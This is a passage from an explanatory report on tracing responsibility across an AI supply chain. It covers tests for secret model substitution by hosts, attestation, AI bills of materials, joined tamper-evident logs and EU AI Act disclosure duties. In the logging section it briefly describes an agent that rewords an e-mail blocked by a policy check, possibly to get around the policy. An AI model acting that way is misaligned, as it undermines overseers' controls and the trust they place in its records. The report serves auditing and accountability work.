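Suppose the host diverts 10% of requests, the tester has a 0.42 chance of recognising a diverted reply, and the tester accepts a 5% chance of missing the substitution. Dividing ln(1/0.05), about 2.996, by ε*q*, which is 0.042, and rounding up gives 72 requests. If the host diverts only 1% of requests, the tester needs 714.

The calculation assumes that the tester flags the host after a single tell, which is reasonable only if honest replies almost never contain one. If 1% of honest replies did, 72 requests to an honest host would yield at least one tell about 52% of the time. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5%, no more than about 1 in 1,400 honest replies can contain a tell. When two models are too similar to meet that limit, the tester has to look for a shift in the overall pattern of replies. The number of requests needed then grows with 1/ε², where ε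 is the diverted share, so halving that share quadruples the number of requests instead of doubling it.

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on 17 commercial and open models, mixing replies from pairs of them to imitate a host that diverts 30% of its traffic to another model. With 80 requests, they detected the substitution 85% of the time on average, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. That average excludes 54 of the 272 pairings, which they set aside as hard cases and which included close relatives, such as models within the Qwen3 family. A host that wanted to save money without anyone noticing would probably choose a close relative, so the 85% may overstate how often the method would catch the substitutions that matter most.

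IRIS also ignores temperature changes by design, because they don't save the host money. The vendor might still care about them, since a different temperature could change how often the model drops the deadline.

### Honest hosts that look different

Honest hosts run the same model with different temperatures, penalties and default system prompts. A tester who ignores these differences will accuse honest hosts, but allowing for every legitimate setting may mean missing real substitution. Mei and colleagues recalibrated model equality testing and the rank-based test so that both would rarely flag any of 16 to 18 legitimate configurations. Neither test could then detect a host that diverted 10% of 200 requests. Mei and colleagues had adapted both tests, but a separate trial of model equality testing, with sampling closer to the original, also failed.

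Their own method, API-TAIL, dates from October 2026. It relies on a host's settings affecting every reply, while partial substitution affects only some. The tester needs a genuine copy of the model and 200 replies from the host, each to a different prompt.

1. The genuine copy gives a probability for every word in each reply. From these the tester calculates how surprising the reply was in total, subtracts the surprise that the model would expect from its own choices, and divides by the standard deviation.
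2. The tester finds the temperature at which the scores for the whole batch come closest to adding up to zero. This absorbs most of the effect of the host's settings.
3. The tester counts the replies that still score above 3, and flags the host if there are more of them than an honest host would produce. The limit comes from simulated audits of each legitimate configuration, and it ranged from 5 to 8 replies out of 200.

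Mei and colleagues tested 26 ordinary services that offered Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each. When 10% of requests went to a substitute, they detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and type of request. The previous release of the same model was the hardest substitute to detect. When it came from the developer's own platform and gave long replies, the detection rate was at most 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the traffic diverted.

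The method's accuracy also depends on its list of legitimate settings. When the researchers left penalties off the list, false alarms for the Qwen developer's own service rose from at most 3.5% to 27%. One host that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. In the simulated frauds, the genuine part of the traffic came from a model with default settings, so it's unclear how well the method would catch a dishonest host that also used unusual settings.

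Researchers disagree about what counts as the same model. Zhu and colleagues treat a quantized copy as a substitute, while Mei and colleagues count services that run the model with 8-bit numbers as honest. A customer whose contract names the model but not its precision could test one host with both groups' methods, get opposite verdicts, and have no way to tell which is right.

In the city's chain, the vendor would have to run these tests, because the agency's questions pass through the vendor's prompt and filter, which would distort the comparison. The vendor would learn only how the host behaves during the test. It couldn't determine which model wrote the resident's reply weeks earlier, because a single reply provides too little evidence.

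### Evidence from the host's side

Developers and hosts can provide evidence that customers can't collect. A developer has the genuine model, so it can check how other companies run it. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) mentions one example, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, which checks other companies' deployments of the Kimi models. Customers who use such checks rely on the developer's judgement, and the developer may be competing with the companies it checks to sell the same model.

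An outside auditor can also prepare a test together with the host. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme called SUMMARK, in which an auditor assigns each model a secret set of words and trains a small add-on that makes the model use them more often when it summarises its reasoning. The auditor can later count those words in a published summary without access to the host's machines. The answer itself is not marked, so a host that produces answers and summaries separately could attach a genuine summary to an answer from a cheaper model.

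*Attestation* provides evidence about the machine instead of the text. When a server with secure hardware loads its software and model files, it computes a *hash* of them, a short string that changes if even one bit of the files changes. The chip signs the hash with a key built in by its manufacturer. The customer can verify the signature and compare the hash with the one published for the genuine model. If the customer's encrypted connection also ends inside the attested machine, the gateway can't divert the request to another machine unnoticed.

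*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) states that only certain Nvidia graphics chips support this, and that hosts with other chips, such as Google's or Amazon's own, would need a costly redesign.

IMMACULATE itself relies on *verifiable computation*, in which one computer proves to another that it carried out a calculation correctly. Checking the proof takes much less work than repeating the calculation, but producing it takes much more, so the host proves only a small sample of its replies:

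1. The host publishes a hash of the full-precision model, which commits it to that model without revealing it.
2. While answering each request, the host saves the numbers from which it chose every word, and sends the customer a commitment to them.
3. An auditor sends requests that look like anyone else's, and asks for a proof only after the reply has arrived.
4. The proof shows how far the saved numbers are from those that the full-precision model would have produced.

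Rounding inevitably causes some difference between the two sets of word probabilities, so the auditor looks for large differences. Guo and colleagues measured the difference on a scale from 0 to 1. With a Llama model of 70 billion parameters, it exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of steps when the host used 16-bit numbers, 1.7% when it used 8-bit numbers, and 11% when it secretly ran a model with 8 billion parameters instead.

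Even weak evidence is enough if the auditor checks enough requests. Suppose the host cheats on 10% of requests and the auditor can recognise only 1% of the dishonest replies. The formula for IRIS then gives 3.00 / (0.1 × 0.01), or about 3,000 requests, and Guo and colleagues reach the same number. In their example, the auditor checks 3,000 requests a day and rejects the host if four or more look dishonest, which gives at least a 30% chance of catching it each day. The host would be very unlikely to cheat for a month without being caught.

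The number of audited requests doesn't depend on the host's total traffic, so one auditor could serve all the host's customers. That would suit the city, whose residents ask far too few questions to justify an audit of this size. But a host that cheated only a few small customers could pass, because the auditor's sample would contain hardly any dishonest replies.

Guo and colleagues estimate that fewer than one honest reply in 100,000 would be mistaken for a dishonest one, but they extrapolated this from a few thousand requests. They also assume that the host cheats only to save or make money, so their analysis doesn't cover a host that spends extra to serve an altered model.

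The costs below are the researchers' own figures, and the one for attestation is an estimate that Guo and colleagues cite from earlier work.

| Evidence | Cost | Whom the customer must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| IRIS | About 80 short requests, plus the reference replies collected beforehand | The service used as the reference |
| API-TAIL | Less than $0.16 in requests and two to eight minutes on a graphics chip | Whoever supplied the genuine copy and listed the legitimate settings |
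| SUMMARK | A separate add-on and calibration for each model | The auditor, and the host's word that one model wrote both summary and answer |
| Hardware attestation | About 20% extra computing on Nvidia's H100 chip | The chip's manufacturer, and whoever published the correct hash |
| IMMACULATE | At most 1% lower capacity; each proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as the reply | The auditor, and whoever confirms that the host committed to the right model |

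IMMACULATE does not need special graphics chips, but its prototype generated the proofs in a secure area of an ordinary processor. Users would therefore also have to trust the processor's manufacturer, unless the host used purely mathematical proofs, which are much slower.

Attestation and verifiable computation can provide evidence about an individual reply, but only if someone asks for it in time. Under IMMACULATE, the host may delete the saved numbers after an agreed period. If the resident complains after that, the host can no longer prove which model answered her.

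### Listing what the system contains

A provenance record has to cover every part of the assistant, not only the model. For software, this record is usually a *bill of materials*, a list of components like the ingredients list on a food packet.

Such a list can be very long. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference system from 48 open-source projects that companies use, covering everything from data collection to answering requests. The projects depend directly on 4,664 other software packages. Including the packages that those need in turn, the total is 11,508, with about 392 million lines of code. The city's assistant would probably not use all 48 projects, but even a fraction of these packages would be too many to track by hand.

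In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the latest government guidance on bills of materials for AI, issued jointly by the national cybersecurity agencies of all seven countries and the European Commission. The guidance is voluntary, and France's agency, ANSSI, expects it to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). It adds to the general requirements for software bills of materials, which the US agency CISA and its partners updated in July (*2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, 2026).

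The G7 guidance sorts the entries into seven groups: the list itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. For the city's assistant, the system entry would name the vendor, version and intended use, and describe how data flows between the document search, the model and any outside services. The model entry would give the model's name, version, producer, licence and known limitations, describe how the developer trained it, and include a hash of the model file.

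The list's issuer signs it digitally, which confirms who issued it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its contents are true. Anyone with the model file can compute its hash and compare it with the entry in the list. The city's vendor only rents access to the model, so it has no file to check and would have to copy the hash from the host or the developer. The vendor would need attestation to confirm that the host had loaded the file with that hash.

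Signatures also don't protect against an attacker who gets into the process that produces them. Early in 2026, attackers compromised the automated build system of LiteLLM, a tool that connects applications to models, and published a version that stole customers' cloud credentials. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that malicious software can carry a valid signature in such a case because the legitimate build system produced it. A bill of materials would still have helped customers check whether they had installed the affected version.

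Existing records leave out much of what a buyer would want to know. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automatic tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The bills' average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and about 20 of those points came from basic fields that are always present, such as the document's serial number. About 73% of the bills named a licence and 39% named a dataset. Fields describing the model's training, evaluation, limitations and ethical risks were on average only about 20% complete. The tool can read only what publishers have put on their public pages, so developers may know much more than the bills show.

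### Correct records of models that don't work

Even a complete and accurate bill of materials doesn't show how a system behaves. Patodiya tested 305 model files from the official library of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Seven of them solved at most 6 of 164 programming tasks. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the developers' original files, following the quantization recipe that the published files indicated. All five contained exactly the same numbers as the published versions. Nobody had corrupted or swapped these files, and a hash check would have found nothing wrong.

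The failures came from how quantization affected these particular models. Four of the useless files were low-precision versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. When Patodiya rebuilt this model with an extra calibration step, which uses sample text to decide where rounding does the least harm, three of the four versions solved between 76 and 113 tasks. Yet a smaller model from the same family worked without calibration, so knowing the quantization recipe wasn't enough to predict the failure either. Running 15 tasks on each file, which took about 30 seconds, identified all seven useless files.

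Two training runs with the same data and software also produce slightly different models, so an outsider can't repeat the training and compare hashes. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that a model's hash identifies the file but not the process that produced it. If an attacker had planted a hidden behaviour during training, the hash would still match the bill of materials.

Components can also be incompatible even when each one is correct. The vendor's search tool uses a second model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, and it finds the best match by comparing these lists. If the vendor updates that model without recalculating the numbers for the stored passages, the search gets worse without any error message. The passage about the ten-day deadline might then not reach the main model, even though every entry in the bill of materials is accurate.

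To prevent this, Cesarano and Monperrus propose an equivalent of the lockfile, which programmers use to fix the exact version of every package. For an AI system, it would also record which parts depend on one another, such as the search model and its stored numbers, or a prompt and the model the vendor tested it with. The vendor could fix its own parts this way, but not a model that the host can update or withdraw. The file also would not show which versions handled the resident's question on a particular day, so someone would need to have kept a record of that run.

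## Logs and explanations that pass between organisations

Suppose the resident complains six weeks after receiving the reply. By then the vendor has rewritten its prompt twice and the host may have replaced the model, so inspecting the current system won't show what happened. The agency needs logs, which are files in which software records events as they happen. The log entries for one run, in time order, form a trace.

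### What a record of one run has to contain

Companies that build an AI service into their own software often log its inputs and outputs. But Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), notes that they often fail to log the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, configuration, thresholds and later processing that shaped a particular result. An investigator in the city's case would need all of these and a few more.

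| Item | Who holds it | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The resident's question and earlier messages | The vendor; the host receives a copy | The text itself |
| Model version | The host | Everything except the name that the vendor asked for |
| Full prompt, including the agency's settings | The vendor and the host | The text itself |
| Retrieved passages | The vendor; the agency holds the documents | The wording on the day |
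| Settings such as temperature | The vendor for those it sends; the host for its own defaults | The host's defaults |
| Thresholds, such as the score at which the filter acts | The firm that rents out the filter | The value in force that day |
| Tool calls | The vendor and the tool's operator | The data sent and returned |
| Permissions and approvals | The vendor; the agency, if its staff approve actions | Who approved what, and when |
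| Filter decisions | The filter's owner; the vendor can compare the text before and after | The deleted sentence |
| Later processing, such as layout | The vendor | The whole step |

Default settings cause some of these gaps. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes software for producing traces and standard names for their fields. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording the model's name, the temperature and the amount of text. It recommends leaving out the wording of prompts and replies, retrieved documents and the data that tools exchange unless someone opts in, because this content is bulky and sensitive.

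Even a vendor that opts in may keep too little information. OpenTelemetry's minimum record for each retrieved document is an identifier and a relevance score, without the text. If the agency rewrote its page on part-time work after the complaint, the identifier would lead to the new version. An investigator might then wrongly conclude that the model had been given a clear statement of the deadline.

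OpenTelemetry has one field for the model that the software requested and another for the model that answered. The host supplies the second value, so it would reveal an announced upgrade but not a secret substitution. The provider's name can also be wrong, because many hosts offer other companies' models through an interface that copies OpenAI's, and the logging software may be unable to distinguish these hosts from OpenAI.

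Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out access to models through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* describes a log that includes each request's time, identifier, model, and full input and output. The log is off by default and doesn't cover every route by which customers can reach a model. When a customer turns it on, the entries are stored in that customer's own account. If the city's host worked the same way, the log would belong to the vendor, and it would include the resident's question only if the vendor had turned logging on beforehand.

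One missing field can make a question unanswerable, however much else the log contains. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows this for rules that a program can check against a log. Such a check can find that the system complied, that it broke the rule, or that the record is insufficient to tell. Suppose the agency's rule is that the filter must never delete a deadline. If the filter's log notes that it edited a reply but not which words it removed, the record is insufficient for every edited reply, however many there are.

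A log with no entry for a step is also ambiguous, because either the step didn't happen or the software didn't record it. Nian and colleagues suggest that systems may need to mark the start and end of each phase. The city's filter would then add an entry even when it changed nothing.

Agents need fuller records because they retry failed actions and sometimes ask people for approval. In one example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an e-mail, a policy check blocks it, and the agent changes the wording and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the final e-mail, a reader can't tell whether the agent was getting around the policy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers of agents also log rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced decisions, and that users be able to inspect what an agent did for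 them.

A trace shows what happened, but not what each company knew at the time. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that records cover both. It would judge a company by what a reasonably informed company in its position should have foreseen, so that a company couldn't escape responsibility by keeping poor documentation. The city would therefore need to keep earlier complaints and test results with the traces. If the filter's owner had warned the vendor in March that the filter deletes sentences about losing benefits, the trace from May wouldn't show the warning.

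### Joining the logs

Each company's log covers only its own part of the run. To join them, every system has to attach the same identifier to its entries for that run. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, sets out how web services pass such an identifier along. A request carries a line like this one:

`traceparent: 00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

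The first two digits give the version of the format. The long string after them is the trace identifier, which stays the same throughout the run. The shorter string identifies the step that sent the request, and each system replaces it with one of its own before calling the next. The final digits indicate whether the sender may have recorded the request. Together, the entries form a tree that shows which step called which.

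A system that receives a request without this line creates a new trace identifier. Suppose the filter company's network equipment strips out lines it doesn't recognise. With the identifiers shortened, the logs would look like this:

| System | Trace | Own step | Called by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's application | 4bf9 | a1 | (start) |
| Document search | 4bf9 | b2 | a1 |
| Host | 4bf9 | c3 | a1 |
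| Rented filter | 77e0 | d4 | (start) |

Both the vendor and the filter's owner have complete logs, but nothing connects 77e0 to the resident's question. They could try to match entries by time, but if their clocks differ by up to two seconds either way and the filter handles 50 messages a second across all its customers, about 200 entries would fit. Comparing the text would narrow these down if the filter's owner had kept it.

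Companies sometimes start a new trace deliberately to protect privacy. W3C allows this but asks that it be done as rarely as possible. Companies are most likely to do it at the boundary with another company, where the city most needs the traces to be connected. A service that logged both the old and new identifiers would preserve the connection without passing on the old identifier.

If a host doesn't carry the trace identifier, its customer can sometimes add it. AWS automatically fills in every field of its log entries except one, which holds labels the customer supplies. The city's vendor could put the trace identifier there, or store the host's request identifier with its own log entry. Someone has to set up either method before the run.

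Tools have to agree on where the identifier goes. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, has documented the location since its July version. An earlier design note for the protocol explains that the exact name matters because traces would break if some software used `traceparent` and other software added a prefix, even if both sent the right identifier.

The other fields don't have agreed names yet. Wang (2026) reports that OpenTelemetry moved its conventions for generative AI to a separate project in June, and that this project had made no official release by 21 August. An international standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, is also in development. Smith (2026) reports in *Two standards, one architecture* that it had reached its final draft by June but wasn't yet complete. For now, companies that want to join their logs should also record which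 version of the field names they used.

Even when the identifiers match, the tree shows only the order of calls within a run. It can't place the run before or after an outside event. Suppose the host's records show a switch to a new model at 02:00:00, and the vendor's log puts the resident's question at 01:59:58. If the clocks may differ by five seconds, nobody can tell which model answered her. Companies can avoid this by synchronising their clocks to a common source, but only if they record times. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which researchers ran existing agent records through an automatic rule checker. The records rarely included approvals and never included timestamps.

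Many companies save money by recording only a sample of requests. If four companies each picked 10% at random, all four would record the same request only once in 10,000. They can avoid this by basing the choice on the trace identifier, so that all four pick the same 10%. The final digits of the W3C trace header serve a similar purpose, but they are only a recommendation, because a careless or malicious caller could otherwise run up another company's costs. Even a coordinated 10% sample would miss the resident's question nine times out of ten, so a benefits office has good reason to ask for a record of every run.

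The joined record also stays complete only until one of the organisations deletes its logs. If the agency keeps its logs for two years, the vendor for 90 days and the host for 30, the host will have deleted its logs by the time someone complains six weeks after the event.

The *Singapore Consensus* assigns the operator of the software that coordinates the agents the job of keeping these trails coherent across organisations. In the city's system, the vendor is that operator. It can pass the identifier to its direct suppliers but can't make them keep it.

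### Making a log convincing to another company

If the vendor and the filter's owner disagree about who removed the deadline, each has a reason to doubt the other's log. Nian and colleagues rank the protection of logs in four levels:

- At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed.
- At level 1, the system allows new entries but no deletion or reordering.
- At level 2, each entry includes a hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks every later link.
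- At level 3, the system also signs the entries digitally, and outsiders can check them without relying on the company's own software.

A hash chain doesn't stop the log's owner from changing an entry and recalculating all the later hashes. Another party can detect this only if it has a copy of one of those later hashes, made before the change. As with a bill of materials, a signature doesn't make an entry true.

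The extra work seems to add little delay. Nian and colleagues describe a program that checks each tool call before it runs and keeps signed, chained records. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a typical model takes one to 30 seconds to reply. But the program reliably recorded only the immediate caller, not the full chain of companies behind the call. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a working tamper-evident log, but leaves to future research the coordination among many writers at scale that the city's chain would need.

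None of these levels shows that a log is complete. To address this, *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for systems of AI agents. The design assumes that the people or software under investigation produced the record and may have tampered with it. In it, separate programs called witnesses record every model call, tool call, message between agents, change to memory and handover of a task. The witnesses run in secure hardware, where the agents can't influence them, and number the entries in each channel in order. If the filter's entries run 4117, 4118, 4120, entry 4119 is missing. The witnesses also regularly publish a hash of all their entries to date, so nobody can fill the gap later without detection.

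The numbering covers only what passes a witness. If the vendor's software had a second route to residents that skipped the filter and its witness, there would be no gap in the numbers. Sardianos and colleagues therefore require the deployer to list all known channels, including unmonitored ones, in a signed statement before the system starts. An investigator can then distinguish evidence that nobody planned to collect from evidence that has disappeared.

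They also sort findings into four tiers, each of which permits a stronger conclusion.

| Tier | Evidence | What an investigator may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible account based on the trace | Nothing yet, but it suggests what to test |
| E1 | A sealed trace from one witness, with proof that the entries are unaltered and none is missing | What the system recorded, and what to repair |
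| E2 | The same, plus reruns with something changed and a stated margin of error | What caused the outcome |
| E3 | The same, confirmed by independent witnesses under separate control | Which person or organisation was behind the cause |

The tier that an investigation can reach depends on preparations made before the incident. Without sealed recording, an investigation can't get past E0. Sealed recording and enough saved data for reruns make E1 and E2 possible, and E3 also requires standing commitments between the organisations. If staff at the city's vendor can edit its logs, nobody may conclude from those logs, under this scheme, that the filter caused the omission.

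That is stricter than the city needs for repairs. A company debugging its own product, as Anthropic did with Claude Code, has little reason to suspect its own records, and the vendor could reasonably rely on E0 evidence to fix the filter. The higher tiers are useful when one company wants to make another pay. The vendor and the filter's owner have opposing interests, so matching records from both would be persuasive. They would be less persuasive if both companies used the same outside logging service, because one fault there could affect both records.

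E2 may not be achievable for a rented model. Sardianos and colleagues advise against claiming it when a host can change a closed model without notice. E2 is easier to achieve for the filter. If the vendor kept the draft and the filter's owner kept its old version, they could run the draft through that version again without using the model.

Sardianos and colleagues have designed HANSARD but haven't built it, and they don't know whether companies could afford to run it at full traffic. They call the question of when reruns are valid the largest gap in their work.

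Nian and colleagues describe a method that can partly substitute for missing logs. It subtly adjusts each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, so that an auditor with the keys can estimate which agent wrote which passage. When the researchers removed all the agents' names from the output, the method still attributed 21.5% to 24.5% of it correctly, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. It wouldn't help the resident, because her complaint is about a sentence that someone's software removed.

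### Personal data in the logs

The resident's question shows that she receives a rent supplement and has just started a job, and her earlier messages may reveal much more. The record that is most useful to an investigator is therefore also the one that intrudes most on her privacy. Contracts and data-protection law may limit what the companies can pass to one another, which also depends on how they store the data.

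Under OpenTelemetry's guidance, a company can leave the text out of the trace, include it, or store it elsewhere and include only a reference. OpenTelemetry recommends the third option for live systems with sensitive data, because the company can then control access to the text separately. The city's vendor could share the identifiers, times, versions and settings with all its suppliers, and share the text only with the people investigating a complaint.

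W3C requires that the shared identifier contain no personal information, so a vendor can't use a resident's case number. It recommends using random numbers instead. A supplier can still use a random identifier to recognise several requests as part of the same transaction, though W3C considers this risk more theoretical than practical.

Companies can also exchange hashes. In HANSARD, each organisation publishes hashes of its log but discloses the contents only under legal process, with proof that they match the hashes it published at the time. Organisations can easily keep hashes for years, but they may have to delete the log text much sooner. The EU AI Act requires some logs to be kept for at least six months, which Sardianos and colleagues consider short for a lawsuit.

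Hashes can remain useful after a company deletes the text. If the host deletes its copy of a draft after 30 days and the vendor still has one, the host can use its old hash to confirm that the vendor's copy hasn't been altered. This works only if both hashed exactly the same text in the same format.

A plain hash doesn't always hide the data it was made from. A nine-digit identity number has only a billion possible values, and an ordinary computer can hash them all within minutes and look for a match. Adding a long secret random number before hashing prevents this, but the company then has to keep that number to prove later what data it hashed.

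Removing personal details is another option, but how much useful evidence this loses depends on the failure. The sentence that the filter deleted, "Report the job within ten days or you may lose your entitlement", identifies nobody. The filter's owner could give the agency most of what it needs by sharing that sentence with the rule and threshold that removed it. But if the deadline had disappeared because the resident reads her answers in Spanish, a record without her language would hide the cause. The vendor could then run a test with an invented resident who has the same language and a similar history, although the test might not reproduce the fault without her actual messages.

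*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* suggests research on differential privacy for sensitive logs. This technique adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal almost nothing about any one person. The vendor could use it to publish roughly how many replies lost a deadline each month, but not to explain what happened to one resident.

### When companies pass on explanations instead

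A supplier that won't share its records or its model may still offer to explain what its part did. Hopkins and colleagues examined what happens when each company explains only its own model and the last company combines the explanations. Their example is a hiring tool that uses other companies' software to process applications.

The explanations they studied are *local linear explanations*. To produce one, a company makes many small changes to an input, observes how the output changes, and fits the straight-line relationship that best matches those changes. This relationship shows how much each feature matters near that input. LIME, a widely used method, works this way.

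Suppose the city adds a tool that ranks applications for emergency rent help. One company's model estimates each applicant's need, and the vendor's model turns that estimate into a priority score. The first company explains that each extra hour of weekly work lowers the need estimate by 2 points. The vendor finds that each point of need adds 3 points of priority. The vendor multiplies the two figures and tells an applicant that an extra hour of work lowers her priority score by 6 points. This is the chain rule from calculus, the right way to combine such explanations. But if both figures are 20% too large, the product is 44% too large.

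Hopkins and colleagues prove a general limit for a chain of *d* models in a row. Write *e* for the expected squared error in the explanation of the model at the start of the chain. The expected squared error at the end is then at most

*C*₃^(*d*−1) × *e* + *C*₄ × (1 + *C*₃ + … + *C*₃^(*d*−2))

where *C*₃ and *C*₄ depend on the size of the explanations, the number of features and how noisy each company's estimates are. The first part is the original error, magnified at each step, and the second is the error that later companies add. With *C*₃ = 2 and *C*₄ = *e* = 1, the limit is 3 for two models, 7 for three and 15 for four. Hopkins and colleagues also show that the limit is tight, so a better proof couldn't lower it in general. It grows exponentially only if *C*₃ is above 1; below that, it levels off.

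The proof assumes that the models respond smoothly to small changes, that the explanations stay within a fixed size, and that the inputs to each model average to zero. It also assumes that each company's errors are random, average to zero and are independent of everything upstream. If the companies all used the same flawed method, their errors might be in the same direction, which the theorem doesn't cover.

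The researchers then ran simulations with small three-layer neural networks on artificial data with 12 features. They varied the length of the chain and the number of suppliers feeding into each model. For each of 100 inputs in 50 simulations, they compared the combined explanation with one that LIME produced with access to the whole chain. The two explanations pointed in increasingly different directions as the chain grew longer or the number of suppliers per model increased.

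They also measured how much a person following each explanation would have to change her circumstances before the decision flipped. The combined explanation consistently required a bigger change, so an applicant who followed it would put more effort into the wrong things. Both explanations were LIME estimates from as few as 50 samples, so the experiment compares two approximations without measuring either against the truth.

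The theorem and the simulations don't apply directly to the city's assistant, because replacing one word with another isn't a small numerical change, and a filter that either deletes a sentence or leaves it alone has no slope to measure. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that their result is a reason to be careful with any information that companies pass along a chain. That is sensible, but the size of the problem for language models is unknown.

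Language models can also write explanations of their own behaviour, as the PocketOS agent did in its confession. HANSARD stores such explanations as the system's output, never as evidence of what caused its behaviour. If the vendor's model and the filter company's model each wrote a paragraph about the missing deadline, combining the two wouldn't make either more reliable.

The alternative is to test the whole chain at once. With LIME, each explanation typically takes hundreds or thousands of requests to the upstream models, and Hopkins and colleagues expect the cost to deter most companies. The agency could ask for something cheaper, such as the replies from the vendor's reruns with the long passage and with a shorter one.

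## What the law obliges each party to disclose

The agency can ask its vendor for reruns, drafts and logs, but the vendor may refuse unless a contract or a law requires it to provide them. If the city is in the European Union, the main law on the subject is the AI Act of 2024.

Under the Act, the *provider* of a system is the organisation that develops it, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name, so the city's vendor is the provider of the assistant. The developer is the provider of a *general-purpose AI model*, and the agency is the deployer. The host has no role of its own in the Act.

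Most of the duties cover only *high-risk* systems, which include those that screen job applicants or judge eligibility for public benefits. An assistant that only answers questions probably isn't high-risk, while the tool that ranks applications for emergency rent help probably is. The European Commission's guidelines on this classification were still a draft in the summer of 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

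| Who must inform whom | Provision | What they must pass on | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer to vendor | Article 53(1)(b) | Documentation of the model | 2 August 2025 |
| Component suppliers to vendor | Article 25(4) | What the vendor needs in order to comply, as set out in a written agreement | 2 December 2027 |
| Vendor to agency | Article 13 | Instructions for use | 2 December 2027 |
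| Agency to vendor | Article 26 | Risks and serious incidents that it notices | 2 December 2027 |
| Vendor to national authority | Article 73 | Serious incidents | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| Developer of a very capable model to the EU's AI Office | Article 55 | Serious incidents | 2 August 2025 |

The three duties dated December 2027 were originally due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. High-risk systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices, have until August 2028.

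White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* points out that the delay covers only Chapter III. Article 73 is in another chapter and kept its original date. But it concerns high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems are among those postponed, so it probably has little effect before December 2027.

Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. New copies of the same system share the exemption, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A vendor therefore has a reason to launch before the duties begin, and may also have a reason to argue that replacing the model inside its product isn't a significant change.

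### What the developer must document

Article 53(1)(b) requires the developer to keep documentation of its model up to date and give it to companies that intend to build on the model. The documents must give those companies a good understanding of what the model can and can't do. Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum contents, which include:

- the tasks the model is meant for, and the kinds of system it can be part of;
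- its release date, licence and acceptable-use policy;
- its architecture and number of parameters;
- the formats and maximum length of its inputs and outputs;
- the type and origin of its training data, and how the developer selected them.

The information listed in Annex XII helps a vendor choose a model but is much less useful to one investigating a complaint. The list doesn't include test results or which version a host was running on a given day. A developer that knew its model tended to omit conditions from long passages might have to mention this as a limitation, but the annex doesn't name such failures.

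Developers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing *systemic risk*, must also document adversarial tests. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* describes the resulting files as transferable to downstream companies. But the Act doesn't clearly entitle the vendor to those test results.

Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from Article 53(1)(b) unless their models pose systemic risk. If the city's host had downloaded an exempt model, the vendor might have to rely on whatever the developer chose to publish.

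The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these developers, has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. Its powers range from asking companies for information to fining them, as Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute explains in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

### What other suppliers must agree to provide

Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act covers everyone who supplies a part of a high-risk system. The supplier and the system's provider must specify in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider will get, and this must be enough for the provider to comply with the Act. The amended text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, lists AI models among the parts. In April, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* had reported that negotiators wanted the article to cover developers of general-purpose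 models.

Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools from its requirement for a written agreement, but it doesn't exempt suppliers of open general-purpose models. The developer of a downloadable model may therefore owe the vendor a written agreement even when it has no duty to send the vendor Annex XII documents. It's hard to see how that would work when the developer doesn't know who has downloaded the model.

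The most detailed study of this provision, Schnurr's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), identifies two routes that information could take. For example, the vendor rents a filter that runs on the developer's model. Under a *bilateral* arrangement, the developer would inform the vendor about that model directly. Under a *sequential* one, the developer would inform the filter's owner, which would pass on what the vendor needs.

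The wording of Article 25(4) suggests the bilateral route, but the vendor can't sign an agreement with a supplier it has never heard of, and the developer may not know that its model is part of a high-risk system. Schnurr therefore recommends the sequential route, which follows existing contracts.

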